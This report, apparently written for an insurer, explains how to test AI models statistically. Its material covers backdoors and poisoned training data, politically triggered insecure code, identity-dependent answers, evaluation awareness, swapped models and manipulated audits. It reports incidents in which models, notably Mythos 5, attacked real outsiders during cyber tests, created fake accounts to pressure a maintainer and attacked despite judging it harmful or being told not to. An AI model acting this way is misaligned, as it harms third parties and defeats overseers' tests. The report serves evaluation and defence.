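Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

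After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. An assistant that handles 80,000 exchanges a day, roughly as many as Airbnb's, could therefore fail up to 80 times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the firm would need about 240,000 tests with no failures. At a minute per answer, checking them by hand would take 4,000 hours.

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a single failure in the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which for 3,000 tests means 126 failures a day. The firm can't repair that one fault and count the other 2,999 passes as a clean run. It has to test the repaired system on new cases.

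A second model could check the answers first, so that people would have to read only the ones it flagged. If it caught nine failures in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate would be only about 11% higher than if people read every answer. But if both models tend to make the same mistakes, people could not safely skip the answers it didn't flag.

The bound fails when the tests don't resemble real use. If the insurer generates 3,000 letters from 30 templates, and all the letters from one template pass or fail together, it has in effect run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%. Missing cases are a bigger problem. If 1% of the assistant's exchanges are in a language that the tests left out, the model could fail on all 800 of those exchanges every day, however many tests it had passed in other languages.

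A failure rate can depend heavily on which cases are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million of its own transcripts and found no other incidents as severe, a rate of about 1 in 120 million. But in most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to break into an outside system. Three of the four incidents came from about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, a rate of about 1 in 47,000.

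Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a cyber-security test, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran with internet access switched on. This rate is only loosely comparable with the figure of 1 in 120 million, because the models and tasks differ. Still, a firm that plans to give a model internet access and a hard technical goal would learn almost nothing from the lower figure.

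### Backdoors and poisoned training data

Against a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the tests, 240,000 clean results are no better than 3,000.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays a dishonest supplier to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier behaves normally, but the supplier can change its decision on any input by altering that input slightly.

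One version of the proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. An auditor who could find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and a clean one disagree could also forge signatures. The proof therefore assumes that the auditor has limited computing power and that the signature scheme is secure. It applies to any classifier, but only if the auditor has black-box access. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the added signature check.

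A second version of the proof holds even if the auditor has the weights and the training data. It depends on further cryptographic assumptions and covers only certain simple kinds of network, which don't include today's language models. So the proof rules out a query-only test that catches every backdoor, but leaves open whether auditors with the weights can catch the backdoors that attackers actually plant.

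A backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue, can survive a developer's usual safety training. Researchers at Anthropic showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using language models they had deliberately trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a cue such as the year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that these backdoors lasted better in larger models and that further training could strengthen them. *Sleeper Agents* did not show that any commercial model has a backdoor.

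An attacker may not need to work for the developer, because language models learn partly from public web pages. An October 2025 study by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. UK AISI concluded that poisoning may be easier than people had believed. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and it remained unclear whether so few documents could teach a model something more complicated or would be enough for much larger models.

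### Scanning open-weight models

Malware scanners can't find a backdoor in a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for the trigger, the input that activates the backdoor. The underlying paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor into them. The scanner therefore tries to make a model reproduce those examples, picks out recurring phrases, and ranks them by how they affect the model's outputs and internal activity.

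*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models.

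If the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model contains a backdoor, a clean result from a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors would cut that chance to about 0.12%. This assumes the attacker used the kind of backdoor Microsoft tested the scanner on. The scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. A firm can tolerate some false alarms because it can test the suspected trigger on an isolated copy of the model.

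The scanner is weaker against triggers that vary or depend on context. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also lists such triggers as still difficult to detect. The project *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as any hint that the year is 2028, rather than by a fixed phrase. It succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

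A test can give a reviewer a useful clue even if it doesn't find the exact trigger for a hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a word about deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them activated the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a way to look for triggers without running the model. A statistic calculated from the weights picked out part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, across two small models with fewer than 400 million parameters each. The method did worse on eight models trained to resist it. In each, some part of the weights still pointed to the trigger, but the trigger no longer ranked first overall. Khilar does not propose a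 fix for this.

A backdoor may be easier to notice once it has been triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes on activations have detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. An adopter with its own copy of a model could run such a probe while the model is in use, to warn of misbehaviour. It shouldn't expect an AUC that high, because the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained did far worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data.

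Nearly all of this work requires access to the model's weights, so a customer of a hosted model has to ask the supplier whether anyone has scanned it.

### Studies of Chinese coding models

The House committees relied on CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code when a prompt mentions topics that are politically sensitive in China. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers ran the published weights themselves, so no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the results. They combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who wanted the code, all irrelevant to the task. They sent each prompt five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model. A second language model graded the code for security. In a sample of 85 answers, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, measured against a human's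 grades.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the difference is about eight percentage points.

CrowdStrike reports statistically significant changes for several descriptions but mentions no adjustment for the number of comparisons. With 120, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Other results make chance an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task. In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked for a website for Uyghurs, and every version had severe flaws, while a football fan club's website had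 milder ones.

A smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training a version of the American model Llama on R1's answers, often showed even stronger effects. A firm that checked only where the original weights came from would have missed its connection to R1.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports similar tests from May 2026 on four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt described the user as working for the US government, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. Scores for two other Chinese models rose by 5% and 20%, Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

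These percentages are based on less data than the size of the study suggests. The technical appendix lists 3,389 runs, but because of refusals Booz Allen scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model, spread over many combinations of user, task and language. Refusals can also distort the comparison if a model tends to refuse the tasks on which it would have written the worst code.

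In some experiments, the prompts differed in more than the user's nationality. The prompt for the American user included a paragraph about security reviews and federal standards, while the prompt for the neutral user gave no security guidance. A difference in the model's responses could therefore come from the security paragraph, the user's nationality, or both.

Booz Allen also asked the models to build tools for American agencies to use against China, and gave them matching tasks aimed at Russia. The Russian tasks are a good control because a model that refused military work in general would refuse both versions. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases", but in the study's chart no model's average refusal rate on the China-related tasks is above 80%.

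Neither study can show whether a flaw was deliberate. Both change the prompt and measure the code, and a planted flaw would look the same in these tests as one that arose by accident during training. Like the House committees, CrowdStrike suspects that the flaws are a side effect of political training, in which the model learned to associate certain groups with something bad. Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof of intent but recommends banning the models from government and critical infrastructure.

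CrowdStrike already ran a control that could help to test the accidental explanation. It described the user as run by the Islamic State, but the published results give no separate figure for that description. If the code worsened as much for the Islamic State, a general association with disapproved groups would explain the pattern better than deliberate targeting of China's critics. To establish intent, an investigator would need the developer's training data and internal records.

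A vulnerable program is equally dangerous to the insurer whether the weakness is deliberate or accidental. Intent matters more for deciding how far to trust further tests, because an attacker can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, whereas an accidental weakness isn't designed to escape testing.

Both studies also show that running each prompt once is not enough, yet Booz Allen says most companies test models this way before buying them. A firm would need about 400 answers with the suspect phrase and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%.

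### Models that respond to who is asking

A trigger can also be something testers supply unintentionally, such as their own names. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can include the user's e-mail address in the text the model reads. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues examined the effect of the user's identity in an August 2026 study published by the AI research organisation Transluce. They gave Claude the same tasks under 280 identities, 70 in each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and an invented sample of the American public.

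The model had to predict how it would act in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a borderline harmful request. The user's identity should not have affected its response to any of these tasks.

When the user was named as a well-known AI figure, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. These average differences are small but far too consistent to be chance. The name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, had one of the largest effects. It lowered Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said by 5.0 points, and Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often.

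The researchers then compared her with ordinary users on 24 models from several developers. Reported confidence was lower with her on 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant on 16.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed this. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning referred to a possible test in 1.5% of trials and to the user's identity in 0.84%. Confidence still fell when the researchers switched reasoning off. Some older models among the 24 often referred to the user in their reasoning, with GLM-4.6 doing so in 64% of its traces. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3% but still changed their answers.

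Zhong and colleagues found nothing clearly harmful. On average, Claude refused well-known AI figures about as often as it refused anyone else, and most of the changes were in its predictions about itself rather than in how well it did a job. But Claude also showed a weaker version of the effect with invented employees of AI organisations, so an auditor who logs in with a safety institute's e-mail address may see slightly different behaviour from what customers see. The insurer can easily avoid this by running its tests from ordinary clerks' accounts, with its real company name and normal settings.

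### Replays of the UK cyber-security test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, matters most when the model could do real damage. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against outsiders on the live internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

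During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that belief explained its actions. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

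With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

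An auditor who interviewed Mythos 5 about its conduct would therefore have got reassuring answers and learned little about what it would do halfway through a long task. The explicit ban worked in most runs but not all, so adopters have reason to enforce important limits through permissions as well as instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such a ban would normally appear in the main instructions, where it might work better.

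The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason its reasoning gave for stopping short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
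| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have carried on, and OpenAI's later models did try to deliver attacks. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because its reasoning identified an attack as wrong or outside the task, which is more reassuring for a buyer.

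Even that may not carry over to real use. The possibility that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it reliably acts as people intend) appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. It appeared far more often in the reasoning of the later Claude models, which attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models improved or just became better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

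A test can overstate the danger if the model attacks more than it would in real life because it believes its targets are simulated, or understate it if the model attacks less because it recognises that its conduct is being tested. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model states that nothing is real, partly because Mythos 5 wrongly described real people as not real.

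### Comparing tests with later use

Some evidence suggests that tests before release miss concerning behaviour. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, an earlier model, a 24-hour review before letting it work more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, under monitoring. This is one model's history, so it can't show how often tests that find no problems have missed one. UK AISI found no spontaneous attempts by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might have recognised the evaluation.

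To learn whether tests catch hidden or rare behaviour, researchers would have to follow many models from testing into use. Before each launch, they would publish the test result and the upper bound it implies for the failure rate. Once the model was in use, reviewers who didn't know the test results would check a random sample of its real work. If failure rates in use stayed below the bounds about 95% of the time, buyers could rely on those bounds for similar work. If they often exceeded the bounds, the tests would be missing failures that occur in use.

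The insurer can do a small version of this. After 3,000 tests with no failures, it could check 3,000 randomly chosen letters from the first months of real use. At the highest failure rate consistent with the tests, it should expect about three failures. Eight or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so if the insurer finds that many, it should conclude that its tests differed from its real post.

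To account for evaluation awareness, the comparison has to include how well a model can tell tests from real work. Researchers could mix recorded jobs from real use with test scenarios and have the model label each one. If its labels were no more accurate than chance and it still behaved well in the tests, recognition would be a poor explanation for its good behaviour. If it could tell them apart, researchers could make the tests gradually more realistic and see whether misconduct rose as recognition fell. The model's labels aren't conclusive, because the outputs of models in the Transluce study rarely mentioned what was affecting them.

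Backdoors need a different trial, because a sample of real work may not contain the trigger either. One team that knows how the scanners work would plant backdoors in some of a large set of realistic models, and another team would scan the whole set without knowing which models were clean. Adopters could then estimate how often the scanners miss backdoors built to evade them and how often they flag clean models. Even a perfect score would apply only to the kinds of backdoor the first team had thought of, and only to models whose weights someone can scan.

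## Whether the audited model is the model the firm runs

A test result describes the copy of the model that was tested. If the insurer downloads Qwen and tests that copy, it knows the same copy is reading its letters. If it uses a hosted model, it can often match only the model's name against an audit report. The supplier may have given the auditor better answers than customers get, may be serving a cheaper model under the same name, or may have changed the model since the audit.

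### Answers prepared for the auditor

Some models behave better when they recognise a test, but a supplier can also make a model look better in an audit without changing it. Meta did something similar with its Ad Library, which regulators and researchers search for fraudulent adverts. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were searching for, ran those searches itself and deleted the scam adverts that came up. The regulators then saw fewer scam adverts, and Meta avoided the cost of vetting adverts systematically.

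A supplier can make a biased model look fair by changing very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends 400 claims to a model that approves or rejects them, 200 from each of two groups, and compares the approval rates. The difference is the demographic parity gap, and the model fails if the gap exceeds a tolerance ε. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point, so a supplier whose gap is one point too wide needs to change only two of the 400 answers. In general it must change at least

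(|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up, where d is the model's real gap on the sample and n_min is the size of the smaller group. Lopsided samples make cheating easier. If only 40 of the 400 claims came from the smaller group, a single change could shift its rate by 2.5 points.

The auditor can include "canaries", queries whose real answers it already knows because it sent them earlier through an ordinary customer account. But if the supplier changed two answers in 400, five canaries would expose it only about 2.5% of the time, and 50 would expose it about 22% of the time.

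Godinot and colleagues therefore hide the audit sample inside a larger set of cases that the auditor and supplier agree on first. The supplier runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers, which lets the auditor detect any later changes. The auditor then picks cases at random and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading a database entry without revealing which one. Roughly, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a one at the position it wants and zeros everywhere else. The supplier's computer multiplies this list by the database without decrypting it, and only the auditor can decrypt the result.

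The supplier knows that an audit is under way and which cases are candidates, but not which answers the auditor reads. To be confident of passing, it has to narrow the gap across the whole list by enough to allow for an unlucky sample. On records of credit-card customers, the supplier had to change 38 answers to hide half of the gender gap in an ordinary audit and 152 under the protocol. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching the supplier rose from 20% to 36%. For race in the COMPAS data, it rose from 68% to 90%. On social-media posts, where the smallest language group made up 8% of the list, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

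These gains assume a cautious supplier. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with a chosen probability, but a supplier might pass with fewer. On the credit-card records, the 152 changes would erase the gap, while about 75 would reduce it to the tolerance and let the supplier pass roughly half the time. Those 75 changes are the same share of answers as in the ordinary audit, so the canaries would catch the supplier no more often. A supplier that faces a heavy penalty for failing would probably not take that risk.

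The protocol also requires the supplier's cooperation and a candidate list that resembles real customers. Even then, private retrieval can't show that customers get the answers on the list. A supplier could answer every candidate case with a fairer model than the one it sells, and only the canaries could reveal the substitution. The cryptography is fast, taking about a tenth of a second for a lookup in a one-gigabyte database. The supplier's main extra work is running the model on the additional cases, which doubled the total in these experiments.

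The insurer can add its own canaries. If the auditor shares some of its queries and the answers it received, the insurer can send the same queries from a clerk's account and compare the answers.

### Testing for a substituted model

A company that charges for a large model can save money by serving a smaller one, or a quantised copy of the same model. To detect this, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted reference copy, such as the weights Meta publishes for its Llama models. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the tester has to compare many answers from each.

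The test scores two answers to the same prompt as similar if they have the same text in many of the same positions. It then calculates

D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

where S is the average similarity between answers from the two sources in brackets. If both sources run the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the two sets as within them, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, the tester can pool the answers, shuffle them into two new sets many times and recalculate D each time. If the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

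In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation, 77.4% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running Llama models at nine companies. Eleven gave answers that did not match those from Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test, which the paper discloses.

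A mismatch doesn't prove deceit, since a host may have compressed the model or implemented a setting incorrectly. A host can also pass the test while using another model for some of its answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave the test a blend of answers from a model and its compressed version. When a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, the test flagged the blend about as often as it would flag an honest host. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either, because the host can instruct it to give another model's name.

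Newer tests are cheaper and use less conspicuous questions. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of true matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of companies that offered the same model. In ten pairs, the two companies' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The test could not distinguish Writer's Palmyra X5, which the company sells as its own model, from an open-weight Qwen model. Bruckner presents these results as statistical deviations, which may have innocent explanations.

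Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested 16 recent models with five multiple-choice questions, asking each question 50 times. For the four models they studied most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. In simulations, it could also estimate what share of the queries went to a substitute, assuming the reseller mixes models at random. A reseller that learned to recognise the five questions could still send them to the real model.

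A model can pass a test of its identity and still perform badly. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined three unofficial resellers that offer well-known models without the developers' regional restrictions. Eleven of 24 services failed the identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on medical exam questions through Google and about 37% through each reseller, although the test matched it to the right model at all three. The insurer should therefore check the model's error rate on the insurer's own letters as well as the model's identity.

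The insurer could run Miao and colleagues' test every week for a few dollars a year. At the usual 5% threshold, a service running the right model would fail two or three times a year by chance, so the insurer should repeat a failed test before it complains. The test works best on resellers, because the developer's own service can act as the reference. If the developer itself swaps a closed model, the insurer has no independent copy and can only compare the service's new answers with earlier ones, which it should start collecting on the day of the audit.

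### When the model changes

Even honest suppliers change their models, and versions with similar names can behave very differently. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in most runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. The newer version did better in this case, but a buyer can't count on every update being an improvement.

Further training on one subject can change how a model behaves on others. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 programming examples, their test could usually detect a change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. Modifying a model can also remove its safeguards cheaply, as with the Zhipu model in the House committees' report.

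The effect of compression depends on the model and the task. When Cai and colleagues stored Llama 3 8B's numbers in eight bits each, its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point. The 70-billion-parameter version's mathematics score did not fall. A firm that tested only general knowledge would have missed the smaller model's drop in mathematics.

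Changed instructions can also shift a model's answers. Miao and colleagues added instructions to unchanged models, such as to answer in lower case or in a set data format. DeepSeek Flash then failed the identity test in at least 99% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was steadier, passing at least 69% of the time after minor changes such as a neutral opening instruction. An auditor's result may therefore not carry over to an application with different instructions. The test didn't measure whether the models got worse at useful work, because its questions asked for arbitrary choices.

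Vadlamani and colleagues point out that suppliers have to correct a deployed model quickly, without retraining it from scratch. These repairs also change the model, so a supplier that fixes a fault the auditors found is then selling a version the auditors haven't examined.

A firm can reduce the problem by using a fixed version. Many suppliers offer the same model under a dated name, which should keep pointing to the same weights, and a rolling name such as "latest", which moves to each new release. The insurer should use the dated name and ask the supplier to confirm in writing that the name also fixes the precision, safety filters and any hidden instructions. The supplier will eventually retire the version, so the contract should require notice and a period in which both versions run, so that the insurer can compare them before it has to switch.

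The comparison is a regression test, which reruns old cases to see whether anything that used to work has broken. Suppose the old version misread 60 of the insurer's 2,000 test letters (3%) and the new one misreads 80 (4%). Because both versions read the same letters, the insurer can count the letters that only one version misreads. Say the new version fixes 25 errors and makes 45 new ones. If neither version were better, those 70 letters would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. If the two error rates had come from separate samples, the difference could plausibly be due to chance. The insurer should also read the 45 letters with new errors. If most are handwritten, it can send handwritten letters to a clerk and still adopt the new version.

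A regression test covers only the cases in its test set, so passing it doesn't show that an auditor's finding about safeguards or hidden behaviour still holds. The insurer could agree in advance which events require more than a regression test.

| Event | What the insurer reruns | What it asks of the external auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New version or further training | All its own tests | A fresh audit of safeguards and hidden behaviour |
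| Compression or a new host | Identity test and all its own tests | Confirmation that the finding covers this precision and host |
| New instructions or filters | Its own tests, including attacks | A fresh test of any safeguard that relied on the old ones |
| Identity test fails twice with no notice | All its own tests, while clerks check the output | Nothing until the supplier explains |

### What provenance records prove

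If the insurer downloads the model's weights, it can check whether they are exactly the ones the auditor tested. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. If the auditor's report lists the hashes of the files the auditor tested, and the insurer's files give the same hashes, the insurer has the same weights. The insurer should take the hashes from the report rather than the download page, because an attacker who replaced the files on that page could replace the hashes there too.

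A digital signature adds evidence of where the files came from. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the secret key approved those files. For a model inside purchased software, an AI bill of materials can list the hashes and signatures the insurer should look for, but the list is only as reliable as the vendor that wrote it.

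None of these records shows that the files are safe. If a developer's employee planted a backdoor before release, the files would still have a valid signature and matching hashes. The records also don't cover the software that runs the model. When Cai and colleagues ran two open-weight models with randomness switched off, the output never exactly matched that of commercial services across 100 prompts, probably because of differences in hardware and software. The insurer should therefore rerun a sample of the auditor's tests on its own machines even when the hashes match.

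A quantised copy has different hashes from the original, so a mismatch may be innocent. It still means that the auditor tested other files.

### Proving which model ran

A customer of a hosted model can't hash the supplier's files. One substitute is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that the machine's owner can't tamper with. The chip issues a signed statement of which software and weights it has loaded, and the customer compares this with published hashes. Cai and colleagues tested this on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, and found that the sealed area reduced output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request.

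The overhead is low enough for ordinary use, but the supplier has to own suitable chips, publish the hashes and let outsiders inspect its serving software. The customer also has to trust the chip maker's keys and security, an objection Song (2026) raises in *FlashProve-Next*. Song dismisses receipts signed by the supplier altogether, because the supplier might be cheating.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust either company. The supplier publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It sends each answer with a proof that the committed model produced that answer, and the customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

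The obstacle is the time it takes to create the proof. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that an answer of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would take 18 days to prove. That estimate seems far too high, because it assumes 803 seconds for every token. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, which implies that the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens at once.

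*Sable*'s own system needs 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token on a 32-billion-parameter model, partly because it runs on a faster chip. A claim letter and answer totaling 1,000 tokens would take 15 to 24 seconds. But its proofs don't yet keep the weights secret, so a developer of a closed model couldn't use it. FlashProve does keep them secret, but according to Song, it takes about 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as a server takes to read the prompt.

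Other designs save time by checking only part of the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that cuts the supplier's work on a 7-billion-parameter model from 388 seconds with zkLLM to a few milliseconds. Its proofs are much larger, at 3.4 megabytes, and include some of the weights.

Song's design checks a random sample of the computation and also covers hidden instructions and the model's precision. It works with the supplier's normal software, while most earlier systems prove a simplified version of the model. In the less strict of its two modes, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics chip, and checking it took about a hundredth of a second. Under the default settings, a supplier could replace almost half of an answer's tokens without being caught. Lowering that limit to a tenth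 of the tokens would multiply the computation needed for the proof by about 6.6.

At these prices, the insurer could ask for proofs on a random sample of letters, provided the supplier had to commit to its record of each computation before learning which letters the insurer would pick. The auditor would also have to include the model's commitment in its report. Otherwise the insurer could confirm which model processed a letter but not whether that model had been audited.

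## Whether external auditors are independent and change decisions

Even if the insurer can prove that it runs the model an auditor examined, the audit report may deserve little weight. The supplier may have paid the auditor, chosen the questions and cut parts of the text. It may also have made no changes after reading the findings.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who edits

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by the research organisation GovAI, warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on a developer for future work or grow close to its staff. Working for free removes only part of the motive. The developer decides who gets access, so an unpaid auditor who hopes to return still has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

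Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault, and that auditors find such faults 80% of the time. A clean report from an auditor who discloses everything lowers that chance to about 2%. If the auditor withholds half of the faults it finds, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 6%. When a paid auditor does report a fault, the finding is just as credible, because the auditor had a reason to leave it out.

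A developer can also get a favorable report from an honest auditor by agreeing only to narrow questions, or by inviting auditors only when it expects to do well. It can ask for redactions too. Some are reasonable, since published instructions for evading a safety monitor would help attackers, but a developer with the right to remove confidential material can also remove the evidence a buyer would need to judge the conclusion. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication, as a way to make audits less frightening to developers. Buyers have reason to object to these clauses, because a developer could use one to keep a bad audit from being published.

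Most proposed remedies deal with pay and personal ties. Apollo Research, an evaluator, generally asks its clients for a market-rate fee, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). California's SB 813 also allows market-rate fees if they don't depend on the result. Charnock and colleagues add rotation of evaluators and a waiting period before an evaluator can join the developer or a competitor. Rotation requires each new team to learn the developer's systems, and few people have the necessary skills.

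None of these rules stops a developer from choosing easy questions. To prevent that, the auditor needs the right to ask for more access and to publish which requests the developer refused.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of each automated hiring or promotion tool, and requires employers to publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

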